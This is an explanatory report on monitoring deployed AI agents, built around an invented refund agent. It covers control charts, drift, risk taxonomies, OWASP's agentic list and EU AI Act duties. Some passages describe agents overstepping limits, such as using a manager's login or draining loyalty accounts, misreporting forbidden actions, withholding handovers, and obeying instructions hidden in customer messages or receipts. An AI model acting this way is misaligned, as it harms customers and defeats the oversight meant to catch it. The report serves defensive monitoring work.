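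After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. New users alone could have this effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 0.2% of experienced users' turns last more than 45 minutes, compared with 0.02% of new users' turns. If each group accounts for half of all turns, 0.11% of turns exceed 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is above 45 minutes. If enough new users then arrive to double the number of turns, experienced users account for only a quarter of them, and the share of long turns falls to 0.065%. The 99.9th percentile drops below 45 minutes, even though neither the model nor any user's behaviour has changed.

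The product around the model can also change. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the agent had gone from reading 6.6 files for each file it edited to reading 2.0. This ratio is a sensible measure of care, since an agent that edits code it hasn't read is likely to break something.

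Her analysis also found a large drop in how much the model reasoned. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that a recent change had removed the reasoning from locally stored transcripts, which had probably influenced this result. The model still reasoned. He also acknowledged two changes in February that would have affected how much it reasoned, so the logging change was at most part of the explanation.

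Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes in the product, including one to the default amount of reasoning and an instruction to be less wordy. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic says each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Separate baselines for each model and product version might have shown the pattern sooner.

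*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several places where drift can start, including users' prompts, the model, the tools, the feedback from users and the policy on refusals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) separates changes in a system's inputs from changes in its predictions. The shop should therefore chart both what customers ask for and what the agent does, and mark every software update on both charts. It can also keep a few hundred old requests and rerun them whenever a measure changes. If the current agent handles them as it did before, the customers have probably changed. This isn't proof, because tests can miss a change in the agent, as Anthropic found when its own tests missed the problem.

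### A control chart for handovers

Suppose that the shop has 2,000 conversations a week with private customers, and that 4% of them normally end in a handover. Chance alone will make the weekly rate vary. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0044

where p is the usual rate and n the number of conversations. This is 0.44 percentage points. A control chart plots the rate each week and draws a limit on either side of the baseline, usually three standard errors away. Here the limits are about 2.7% and 5.3%. If nothing changes, the rate should cross one of them in roughly one week in 370, or about once in seven years.

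One week, the rate falls to 2.1%, which is 42 handovers instead of the usual 80. This is more than four standard errors below the baseline, so the shop should investigate. The agent may have learned to solve problems that it used to pass on, perhaps because of a better model or clearer instructions. Or it may be keeping cases that it ought to hand over. The handover rate is the same in both cases, but other measures differ (all figures invented):

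| Weekly check | Baseline | Greater skill | Failure to ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers among the 30 cases that the rules reserve for staff | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Other handovers | 50 | 12 | 30 |
| Customers who return with the same problem within seven days | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Refunds that staff later have to correct | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The reserved cases are the best evidence, because even a highly skilled agent is not allowed to approve a refund that needs a manager's approval. The last two checks take at least a week, so in the meantime staff can read some conversations of the kind that used to end in a handover. They should also rule out ordinary explanations, such as a broken handover log or an unusually easy week.

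Anthropic paired its measures in a similar way. Among its own employees, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone could have meant that people had stopped paying attention. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded. For its later study of expertise, Anthropic added a stricter measure, "verified success", which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests. The shop could likewise require that the payment company's records show the right refund and that the customer doesn't come back.

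The formula for the limits assumes that conversations are independent, but one faulty batch of kettles can bring in a hundred similar complaints. If the weekly rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points during the reference period, limits based on that figure would be 1.9% and 6.1%, and a rate of 2.1% would not be a signal. For most businesses, it is probably safer to base the limits on past variation between weeks, as long as they have enough weeks to estimate it.

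Narrow groups can also contain too few conversations to reveal a fall in handovers. With only 200 conversations a week, the formula would put the lower limit below zero, so no fall could ever cross it. The shop would have to pool several weeks of data. A baseline should be specific enough to compare like with like but broad enough to include sufficient data.

More charts also mean more false alarms. If the shop followed 20 independent measures, each with a false alarm every 370 weeks, it would have one about every 18 weeks. That is tolerable, but some common methods do much worse. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which compares how records are spread across categories, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 and on fewer than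 two with 200. The shop pays about 70 refunds a day, so it would do better to compare the spread of refund amounts weekly.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each measure when there are many measures. Singh says that it greatly reduced false alarms but made real changes harder to detect. But the detailed results for batches of different sizes show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The data also did not involve agents.

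### Fixed and moving baselines

The shop also has to decide how long its baseline remains valid. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated a group of agents that answered questions, learned from one another and remembered what they had learned. The right answers to some questions changed over time. Limits fixed in an early period led to repeated alarms as the agents adapted. Preventing the agents from updating what they knew reduced their accuracy on the changing questions to about 20%.

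Limits recalculated from the most recent readings largely avoided these false alarms, but any lasting change eventually becomes part of a moving baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that, for an otherwise stable process, once the window contains only readings from after the change, an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had changed. With an eight-week window, the shop would have eight weeks to notice the fall to 2.1% before the baseline contained only readings from after the fall.

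A gradual change might never cause an alarm. If the handover rate fell by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would go from 4% to 2.1% in 19 weeks, yet each week's rate would be only 0.45 points below the average of the previous eight weeks. The experiments were simulations, and many runs used a simple stand-in for the language model, but this weakness follows from how a moving average works.

Helm and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs more than one chart. The shop could use a moving baseline to catch sudden faults and keep the original one to catch slow changes that add up. After a planned update, it will need a new reference period, but someone should first check that the new behaviour is acceptable. Otherwise the standard could drop a little with each release without anyone having decided to lower it.

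### Several measures at once

Some faults are visible only when several measures are viewed together. For example, refunds may rise slightly while identity checks fall slightly, with both staying within their limits. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) presents Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), a method meant to catch both these combined changes and changes in single measures.

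The method first converts each measure into the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its recent average, so that seconds, dollars and error rates become comparable. It then combines the measures into five scores, for capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, users' experience, and economic impact. Each score S has a moving average θ that gives more weight to recent readings:

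θ(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)θ(t − 1)

The method flags a score that is too far from its moving average. With Shukla's default λ of 0.25, each new reading makes up a quarter of the average, and older readings count for progressively less. If a score jumps to a new level and stays there, the gap between the score and the average shrinks by a quarter with each reading, and after eight readings it is only a tenth of the original jump. Like any other moving baseline, the average adjusts to a lasting change, which makes the change harder to detect over time.

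For combinations, AMDM calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the scores usually move together:

D² = (S − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (S − μ)

Here S is now the list of all five scores, μ their usual values, and Σ a table of how much each score varies and how closely it moves with the others. For two measures expressed in standard deviations from normal, z₁ and z₂, with correlation r, this becomes

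D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

At the shop, refunds and identity checks usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.9. In a busy week both are 1.5 standard deviations above normal, and D² is about 2.4. In another week refunds are 1.5 standard deviations above normal and identity checks are 1.5 below. Neither measure would cross a limit of three standard deviations on its own chart, but D² is 45. With two measures, a D² limit of about 9.2 gives a false alarm in 1% of normal weeks, so only the second week triggers a signal. The method detects this change without a rule about identity checks, though someone still has to work out what the signal means.

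Shukla tested AMDM on simulated streams of events from agents doing software, data-quality and credit work. Some of the streams contained artificial faults. For goal drift, in which agents depart from their instructions, the average results over ten runs were:

| Method | Time to detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages alone | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
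| Joint distance alone | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

These results suggest that the two parts work better together than separately, but they depend heavily on the simulation. Shukla also describes 8,400 events from two weeks' use of a real office assistant, in which two people labelled the anomalies, but reports no separate results for them. Shukla puts AMDM's advantage over fixed thresholds at 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the kinds of fault, but the goal-drift figures differ by 6.7 seconds. When Shukla set the method to catch 95% of anomalies, its false-positive rate was 7.5%, which is well below the 18.6% for fixed thresholds but still means 75 false alarms for every 1,000 normal readings.

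Simulated faults also tend to be large. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports that its drift detector separated altered agents perfectly from normal ones, but the altered agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times over the threshold. A smaller change, such as an agent becoming slightly more willing to believe a customer's story, would be harder to detect. The shop has good reason to try joint detection, but should test it on its own past incidents before relying on it.

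### Misconduct in the baseline

All these methods compare an agent with its own past, so they can't find misconduct that was already there. Suppose the shop's agent paid 3% of refunds without an identity check throughout the eight reference weeks. With 490 refunds a week, the limits would be about 0.7% and 5.3%. If the agent carried on as before, the chart would almost never signal. If engineers then fixed the fault, the rate would fall to zero and set off an alarm.

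Helm and colleagues note the same problem for agents that misbehave during the reference period, because that misbehaviour becomes part of the standard they are later judged against. Rare disasters are also hard to detect this way. If an agent gives a stranger control of a customer's account in one of 2,000 conversations, the measured rate changes by only 0.05 percentage points.

Before adopting a baseline, the shop should therefore compare the agent's behaviour in the reference period with the shop's written rules. Software can flag every refund made without an identity check, and the acceptable number of these is zero, even if they were common in that period. Staff also need to read a random sample of trajectories to find faults that no rule covers, although a small sample will probably miss the rarest ones.

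## How are an agent's risk categories chosen at design time?

A risk category is a named class of possible harm, such as acting without authority, that a company sets down when it designs a system. The company can only write rules against harms that someone has thought of, and its choice of categories largely determines what it later tests and monitors.

The shop can choose its agent's risk categories in two ways. It can start with a published list of risks and pick out those that apply to its agent. Or it can start with the agent and ask what could go wrong with each tool, permission and data source, whom it would hurt and how badly. The shop will find different risks with each method, so it would be wise to use both.

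### Starting from the agent's tools

Safety engineers have long asked what happens if a valve opens at the wrong time or fails to open at the right one. Similar questions apply to an agent's tool calls. The shop's agent might pay a refund that isn't due, or fail to pay one that is. It might enter $480 instead of $48, or pay before it has checked the customer's identity. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent might try again and pay twice.

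The shop can go through the rest of the system in the same way, including the text that the agent reads (an invented analysis):

| Part of the system | What could go wrong | Who would suffer | How badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The agent tells a stranger the address on an order | The customer who placed the order | Severely, and nobody could undo it |
| Refund tool | The agent pays the wrong person, or pays twice | Mostly the shop | Up to a few hundred dollars, sometimes recoverable |
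| Handover to staff | The agent keeps a case it should pass on | Customers with unusual problems | Usually mildly |
| Refund rules | The agent works from last year's version | Everyone whom the old rule affects | Mildly, but many people at once |
| Customers' messages | A message contains instructions that mislead the agent | The shop or other customers | As badly as the agent's tools allow |
| Access to the accounts department's payment system | The agent makes payments outside its job | The shop | Severely |

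The accounts department's system appears here only if someone lists everything the agent can reach, not just what its designers expected it to use. Severity also depends on what the tools permit. If the refund tool refuses any payment above $100, a single call can cost at most $100, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 50 such calls and pay out $5,000. A limit per run would reduce the severity much more than a limit per call.

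Two tools that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both look up addresses and send messages can leak those addresses, but an agent with only one of these abilities can't. The retail agent in τ-bench has 15 tools, which make 105 pairs and thousands of longer sequences. Nobody can examine all of these, so it makes sense to begin with pairs in which one tool reads private information and the other could send it out.

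The shop could then group its findings into a few categories, such as unauthorised payments, exposure of personal data, wrongful refusals and missed handovers.

### Scoring autonomy from the code

Engineers can partly automate this inventory. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, which is separate from Anthropic's similarly titled study, proposes scoring an agent from its orchestration code. This code is the part of the scaffold that controls how the model and its tools work together. The score covers the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Scoring doesn't require running the agent, so it costs less than a live test and can't harm anyone.

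Here is how it might work for two versions of the shop's agent, with an invented scale on which 0 means little autonomy and 2 means a lot:

| Question for the code | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: how much money can the agent move? | Up to $100 per run (1) | Any amount (2) |
| Oversight: does a person approve payments? | Above $50 (1) | Never (2) |
| Oversight: does the code stop long runs? | After 30 tool calls (0) | Never (2) |
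| Total | 2 | 6 |

The points are only a ranking, so a rise from 2 to 6 doesn't mean that version 2 is three times as autonomous. But engineers can recalculate the score whenever they change the code, and a jump that large is a good reason to repeat the hazard analysis.

The score measures what the agent could do and who could stop it, but not what the agent tends to do. An approval step earns the same credit whether staff read each request or approve everything within two seconds. A reviewer who reads only the orchestration code will also miss any permissions set elsewhere, such as a company network setting that lets the agent reach the accounts department's system.

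### Building a list from imagined failures

The other starting point is a published list of risks, often called a taxonomy. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, built one for AI agents in the workplace. They began with 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. For each task, they asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, for up to five ways using an agent could go wrong, and told it to consider the agent itself, the people working with the agent, and the wider effects on organisations and society.

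The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each with its severity and whether the agent replaced or assisted a worker. The researchers then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failure cases from a study in which people tried to make live agents misbehave.

They didn't invent the categories from scratch. They matched each scenario to the closest entry in an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks and set aside those that fitted nowhere. They then looked for themes among the leftovers. A theme that belonged within an existing category became a subcategory, and any other theme became a new category. The finished Workplace AI Agent Risk Taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. Fourteen of the categories contain generated scenarios:

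| Group | Categories, with their share of the 8,356 generated scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions 30.6%, defective outputs 8.0%, discriminatory outcomes 4.2%, manipulative behaviour 0.1% |
| Human | Capability erosion 21.3%, physical risks 5.6%, psychological and social risks 4.1%, employment displacement 1.0% |
| Organisational | Operational failures 8.9%, reputational risks 6.2%, financial losses 5.8%, strategic failures 3.5% |
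| Societal | Societal functioning 0.4%, environment and ecosystems 0.4% |

If the shop goes through this list, it will find risks that its analysis of tools missed. Capability erosion includes workers' failure to keep questioning what an agent produces. The shop's staff might get used to approving the agent's refunds without reading them, even though no tool has failed. Discriminatory outcomes might include more refused claims for people writing in a second language. Each refusal could look defensible on its own, so the pattern would be visible only across many conversations.

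The list also can't include details that the analysis of tools would find, such as the shop's dormant loyalty accounts or an order lookup that has begun to return the word "verified". "Financial losses" correctly describes many refund errors, but it gives an engineer nothing specific to test.

Different published lists also have different gaps. La Malfa and colleagues compared theirs with ten others and found that nine fully covered discriminatory outcomes but none fully covered operational failures. (They were checking other lists for categories that they had defined themselves, so theirs was bound to look the most complete.)

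Twenty-six workers also sorted five risks each using three lists. They found a suitable category for 127 of the 130 risks with the new taxonomy, and for 125 and 126 with the other two, so the lists hardly differed. They rated the new taxonomy easier to use than the older generative AI taxonomy in 54 cases, harder in 30 and the same in 46. This advantage is modest, and ease of use doesn't guarantee that two people would put the same risk in the same category.

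### What generated scenarios can and cannot show

La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares in the table describe their collection of scenarios and don't estimate how often anything happens in real workplaces. The table therefore doesn't show that 31% of the harm from workplace agents comes from erroneous actions.

GPT-4o mini generated 8,356 scenarios for 2,078 tasks, or about four per task, regardless of how often people perform each one. If the shop paid refunds 490 times a week and did a stocktake once a year, each task would still contribute about four scenarios. A category's share therefore reflects how readily the model generates scenarios with that kind of harm, along with the choice of tasks and the wording of the prompt.

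The collection also has gaps. Only eight of the 8,356 scenarios involved manipulative behaviour by an agent, yet the real models that AISI tested often failed to admit their forbidden actions. No generated scenario falls in the fifteenth category, geopolitical and security risks, which the researchers formed entirely from the 233 real cases.

Generated scenarios are better evidence of what could happen than of what is common. La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers from ten occupations to rate the plausibility of scenarios from their own line of work, and the average was 4.03 out of 5. Each worker rated the ten scenarios sampled for their occupation, so the 450 ratings appear to cover only about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the total. A second language model rated all the scenarios, with a higher average of 4.81. Even a perfect score would not show that a scenario is common, since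 a customer could plausibly threaten legal action over a $6 mug but may never do so at a given shop.

The scenarios are most useful for slow harms. Incident databases contain only what someone noticed, reported and made public, and people are unlikely to report a colleague who gradually stops reading before clicking "approve". About 17% of the generated scenarios describe workers losing the habit of judging or checking an agent's work. Nearly all the scenarios of capability erosion involve agents that assist people, while 91% of those about financial losses involve agents that work alone. These percentages aren't real frequencies either, but they give the shop a reason to ask whether making staff approve every refund would remove a risk or replace it with another.

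### One refund in two lists

The best-known list for agents comes from OWASP, an open community that works on software security. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, in response to real incidents as well as expert opinion. In one of these incidents, called EchoLeak, hidden instructions caused an AI assistant to leak data. The list is separate from OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, which OWASP (2026) updated in September 2026.

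OWASP organises the list by security threat. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the ten entries as goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Some of these hardly apply to the shop, whose agent works alone and can't run code. The shop should record why it ruled them out, because the next software update may invalidate those reasons.

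The headphones refund falls under different categories in the two lists. The agent gave a stranger $85 in store credit because it took the word "verified" as proof of his identity. In the workplace taxonomy this is an erroneous action, because the agent misread data, though an accountant might file it under financial losses.

In OWASP's list, the shop agent's behaviour probably belongs under tool misuse rather than the more obvious category, identity and privilege abuse. Tool misuse includes the misuse of legitimate tools due to ambiguous prompts or poisoned inputs, and the supplier's new field was at least ambiguous. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, identity and privilege abuse concerns agents that reuse, extend or leak credentials or access they have inherited, whereas the shop's agent used its own refund tool with its normal permissions.

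If the stranger had obtained the same credit in other ways, the categories would change (these placements are a matter of judgement):

| How the stranger got the credit | Workplace taxonomy | OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread "verified" | Erroneous actions | Tool misuse |
| The agent followed instructions hidden in an uploaded receipt | Erroneous actions, or security risks | Goal hijack |
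| The agent used a manager's stored login to skip the check | Erroneous actions | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Staff had stopped reading the refunds they approved | Capability erosion | Perhaps exploitation of trust |

OWASP's categories are more useful to a security team, because each kind of attack needs a different defence. The manager of the refunds department also has to think about staff and customers when there is no attack, so the workplace taxonomy is a better fit for that job.

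The choice of categories also affects the counts. On the Tuesday of the headphones refund, the agent paid five refunds without an identity check, but only one went to the wrong person. The shop would count five erroneous actions if it categorised events by act, or one financial loss if it categorised them by consequence. It can avoid confusing the two counts by recording each event's cause, act and consequence separately, so that staff can sort the same records by either list.

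### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers the choice of risk categories. Under Map, an organisation should document what a system is for, where and by whom it will be used, what its components are (including those from other companies), and how likely and how large its effects on people could be. The shop would therefore analyse its supplier's lookup tool as well as the software it wrote itself.

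Under Measure, the organisation chooses methods and metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. It also documents the risks that it can't or won't measure. If the shop has no good way yet to tell whether its staff still read what they approve, it should keep that risk on the list and mark it as unmeasured. Measure also covers tracking risks over time, including those the organisation did not anticipate.

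The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. An agent that decides who can buy on credit would probably qualify, but an ordinary refund agent probably would not. Article 9, reprinted as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, take measures against the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance.

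These duties continue after the system goes on sale. Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 9 requires the provider to use that data to look for other risks, so the original list of risks may need revising.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 9, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

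It's less clear when Article 72 applies. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains it, so it seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology law, interprets the change this way for AI in regulated products. But the monitoring is partly meant to check that a system still meets requirements such as Article 9, which don't apply yet, and it's hard to see how a provider could check this before they apply. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template instead of the binding one the Act originally provided for.

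### Conduct that nobody foresaw

An agent can do something that isn't on a list fixed in advance. Before the supplier added its new field, the shop might have listed "skips the identity check" but not "mistakes a delivery status for proof of identity". A broad category would still have covered that event. But if the agent compensates a customer with points from someone else's dormant loyalty account, there may be no suitable category. Staff might then put the event in the nearest one, where nobody will notice that it is new, or leave it out.

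The usual remedy is an open category for conduct that a reasonable person would object to but that no other category covers. OpenAI used a similarly open standard in its simulation of Codex tasks, counting conduct to which a reasonable user would strongly object. The shop's staff and its model judge could put any such event into the open category with a short description. Urgent cases would still go straight to the person on duty.

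Someone then has to review the category regularly. Suppose that the shop collects 40 events in three months (invented figures):

| What the reviewer finds | Events | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| The event belongs in an existing category | 21 | Moves it, and clarifies the definition if several people made the same mistake |
| The agent promised delivery dates it couldn't know | 12 | Creates a new category |
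| The agent gave compensation from the wrong source | 5 | Widens "unauthorised payments" to include points and vouchers |
| Nothing was wrong | 2 | Closes the case |

La Malfa and colleagues similarly sorted their leftover scenarios into new categories and subcategories, but the shop would repeat the process every few months. After adding a category, it should search its old trajectories for earlier cases. It also needs to record the date of each change, since otherwise unauthorised payments would appear to rise in the month it began counting vouchers.

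The open category is a poor source of statistics, because people will disagree about what is objectionable and the category's contents change with every review. It also shouldn't hold most of the events. When the workers in La Malfa and colleagues' study used a list from MIT's AI Risk Repository, they put 52% of the risks into one broad category for failures and limitations of AI systems. If half of the shop's events were in its open category, the shop would need to rewrite the rest of its list.

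An open category can be empty because the model judge missed problems. If the shop gives the judge only a list of named categories, the judge will probably flag little outside it. The shop should also ask it an open question, such as whether the agent did anything that the customer or the manager would object to. The judge may still miss conduct that language models tend to class as normal, so staff should read their random sample of conversations without the list in front of them.

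## How is a risk category turned into an indicator?

An indicator is a defined measurement, with a numerator, a denominator and a time window, that stands for a risk category. "Acting without authority" is a category, and nobody can count it as it stands. Someone has to decide which events belong to it, what trace they leave in the logs, and who does what when there are too many of them. For the shop's refund agent, the whole chain could look like this (all details invented):

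| Step | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Category | Acting without authority |
| Harmful event | A stranger receives a refund that belongs to a customer |
| Observable sign | The agent pays a refund without first establishing who is asking |
| Log fields | Conversation number, linked conversations, customer number, every tool call with its time and result, amount, software versions |
| Counting rule | Refund sessions with an unverified refund, divided by all refund sessions, over the latest 20,000 sessions |
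| Detector | A simple rule flags refunds with no earlier identity check, and a model judge confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Threshold | 0.5 per 1,000 refund sessions |
| Response and owner | Within one working day, the head of refunds sends all refunds above $50 to staff until engineers have fixed the cause |

A refund session is one customer's request from the first message to the payment, even if the connection drops and the request takes two conversations.

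The shop should fill in this table from the top. If it started with the log fields, it would probably chart failed identity checks because the identity service already reports them, even though most of those failures happen when customers mistype their own postcodes.

### Defining the concept before measuring it

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls these things constructs and gives socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers infer a person's status from income, education or occupation. The simplest method assumes that income is the same as status, so it will misjudge the status of someone with a small salary and a large inheritance.

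Authority is a construct too. The shop's logs contain payments, checks and times, but no field for whether the agent was entitled to act.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a framework from the social sciences that separates four things people often confuse. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, tied to what can be observed. The instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as classifiers and instructions for human reviewers, and the measurements are those numbers.

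Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers choose which groups to consider, then look for linguistic patterns that define such text, such as equating a group with an animal. The total count of these patterns measures how much demeaning text an output contains. After defining this measure, the researchers decide whether linguists, crowdworkers or a classifier should do the counting.

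For the shop, a workable definition might be that the agent acts without authority if it changes money, data or accounts in a way that the rules reserve for someone else, or allow only after a step it hasn't completed. This covers both an unverified refund and the split refund for the coffee machine, but the shop would need to count a false promise of a refund under another category.

Keeping the definition separate from the detector lets people who can't read code help decide what the indicator counts. On the Tuesday of the headphones refund, seven of the 12 flagged customers had logged in to an account before the chat began. The refunds manager should decide whether a login proves identity. If she doesn't, whoever writes the detector will make that decision, perhaps without noticing.

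Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often choose a measurement instrument without first defining the concept they want to measure. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotypes gave crowdworkers only a broad description of what a stereotype is, so the workers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

A counting rule can also go wrong when the definition is sound. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case that Human Rights Watch found in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling month that started with the claim. Someone whose £1,000 monthly salary arrived on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The shop would make a similar mistake if it matched refunds and identity checks by calendar day. A customer who passed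 the check at 11.58 p.m. and got the refund at 12.03 a.m. would count as unverified.

### Testing whether the rate measures the right thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for. Wallach and colleagues list seven ways of examining it, and each suggests a question about the shop's rate of unverified refunds:

| Kind of validity | Question for the shop |
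|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look sensible to the staff who handle refunds? |
| Content | Does it cover everything in the definition, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a separate count, made by matching the payment company's list against the identity service's records? |
| Discriminant | Does it stay level when only the number of sales changes, or when the identity service loses log entries? |
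| Predictive | Do complaints about missing refunds follow when it rises? |
| Hypothesis | Does it rise on the Tuesday when the lookup tool began to return "verified"? |
| Consequential | What do people do differently because of the number? |

The shop's rate does badly on content because it counts only unverified refunds. It misses the split refund, because the customer had passed the identity check before both payments. It also misses payments made through the accounts department's system and compensation taken from a dormant loyalty account. If the shop charted this rate under the title "unauthorised actions", the chart might show an improvement while the agent was emptying loyalty accounts. The shop could add an indicator for each missing kind of action or give the rate a narrower name.

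The consequences need thought as well. Engineers could lower the rate by making the agent demand two proofs of identity for a $6 mug, and some honest customers would give up. (People can also push an indicator down deliberately, which is a problem for any figure that affects someone's job.)

Consistent results don't show that a measure is valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links validity to systematic errors and reliability to random errors, which make repeated measurements disagree. A model judge that always accepted the word "verified" as proof of identity would make the same mistake on every rerun.

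Validity also depends on where the shop uses the measure. On the telephone line, staff might accept a spoken answer to a security question as proof, so a detector that looks only for an email and postcode check would flag every caller. Wallach and colleagues recommend examining validity again in each new setting and requiring stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

### Fourteen unverified refunds

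Suppose the detector confirms 14 unverified refunds in 20,000 refund sessions (invented figures, like all the others for the shop). The rate is 14 / 20,000, or 0.7 per 1,000 sessions. At about 490 refunds a week, the shop needs 41 weeks to collect 20,000 sessions.

Even if the agent didn't change, another 20,000 sessions could easily produce 9 or 20 cases by chance. The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. For a count of 14, it gives a 95% interval of 7.7 to 23.5, or about 0.4 to 1.2 cases per 1,000 sessions.

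The shop considers every unverified refund unacceptable, and staff investigate each one. Managers use the threshold to decide whether to go further and restrict the agent. With about 2,100 refunds a month, 0.5 per 1,000 is about one case a month, and the managers have decided that more than that is too many to attribute to isolated mistakes.

The threshold of 0.5 lies inside the interval, so the data don't settle whether the agent's underlying rate is above it. What the shop does depends on a rule that it should have chosen beforehand:

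| Rule | The shop responds if | Cases needed in 20,000 sessions | Decision at 14 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The top of the interval is above 0.5 | 4 | Restrict the agent |
| Middle | The measured rate is above 0.5 | 11 | Restrict the agent |
| Lenient | The bottom of the interval is above 0.5 | 18 | Wait |

Under the cautious rule, the agent has to show that it is safe enough, whereas the lenient rule puts the burden of proof on the shop. Both rules are often wrong with samples this small. An agent with an underlying rate of 0.3, well below the threshold, would still trigger the cautious rule about 85% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.7 would fail to trigger the lenient rule about 83% of the time.

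More data would help, but slowly. If the underlying rate is 0.7, the shop would need about 67,000 sessions before the bottom of the interval was likely to exceed 0.5, which would take more than two and a half years. It therefore makes sense to match the rule to the cost of the response. Sending larger refunds to staff for a few weeks costs little and is easy to reverse, so the cautious rule suits it. Replacing the agent is expensive, so the shop could reasonably require stronger evidence before doing that.

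A 41-week window is also too long to catch a sudden fault in time. Five of the 14 cases occurred within 50 minutes on the Tuesday of the headphones refund. At the average rate, two or more unverified refunds would fall on the same day by chance only about once in two and a half years. The shop can therefore add a second threshold of two confirmed cases in one day, at which the person on duty can switch off the refund tool. That rule would have stopped the agent before the third of those five refunds if the detector had been fast enough.

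The same five cases make the interval less trustworthy, because they had one cause and so were not independent. If the shop treats that Tuesday as a single event that produced five refunds, the interval becomes more than 1.5 times as wide, at roughly 0.1 to 1.3 per 1,000.

### Early signs, losses and severity

An unverified refund is a warning that money could go to the wrong person, but not necessarily a loss, since most people who ask for a refund are entitled to it. Suppose that three of the 14 unverified refunds went to the wrong person. The rate of actual harm is then 0.15 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The top of this interval is 14 times the bottom, whereas for unverified refunds it is three times the bottom. Warnings are more frequent than losses, so their rate can be estimated sooner and more precisely.

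But the shop can lose money without making any unverified refunds. A stranger who knows a customer's email address and postcode, for example, will pass the identity check and get the refund. The shop therefore also has to count losses, which it learns about mainly from complaints. If losses rise while unverified refunds stay level, the early sign no longer covers the main way the shop loses money.

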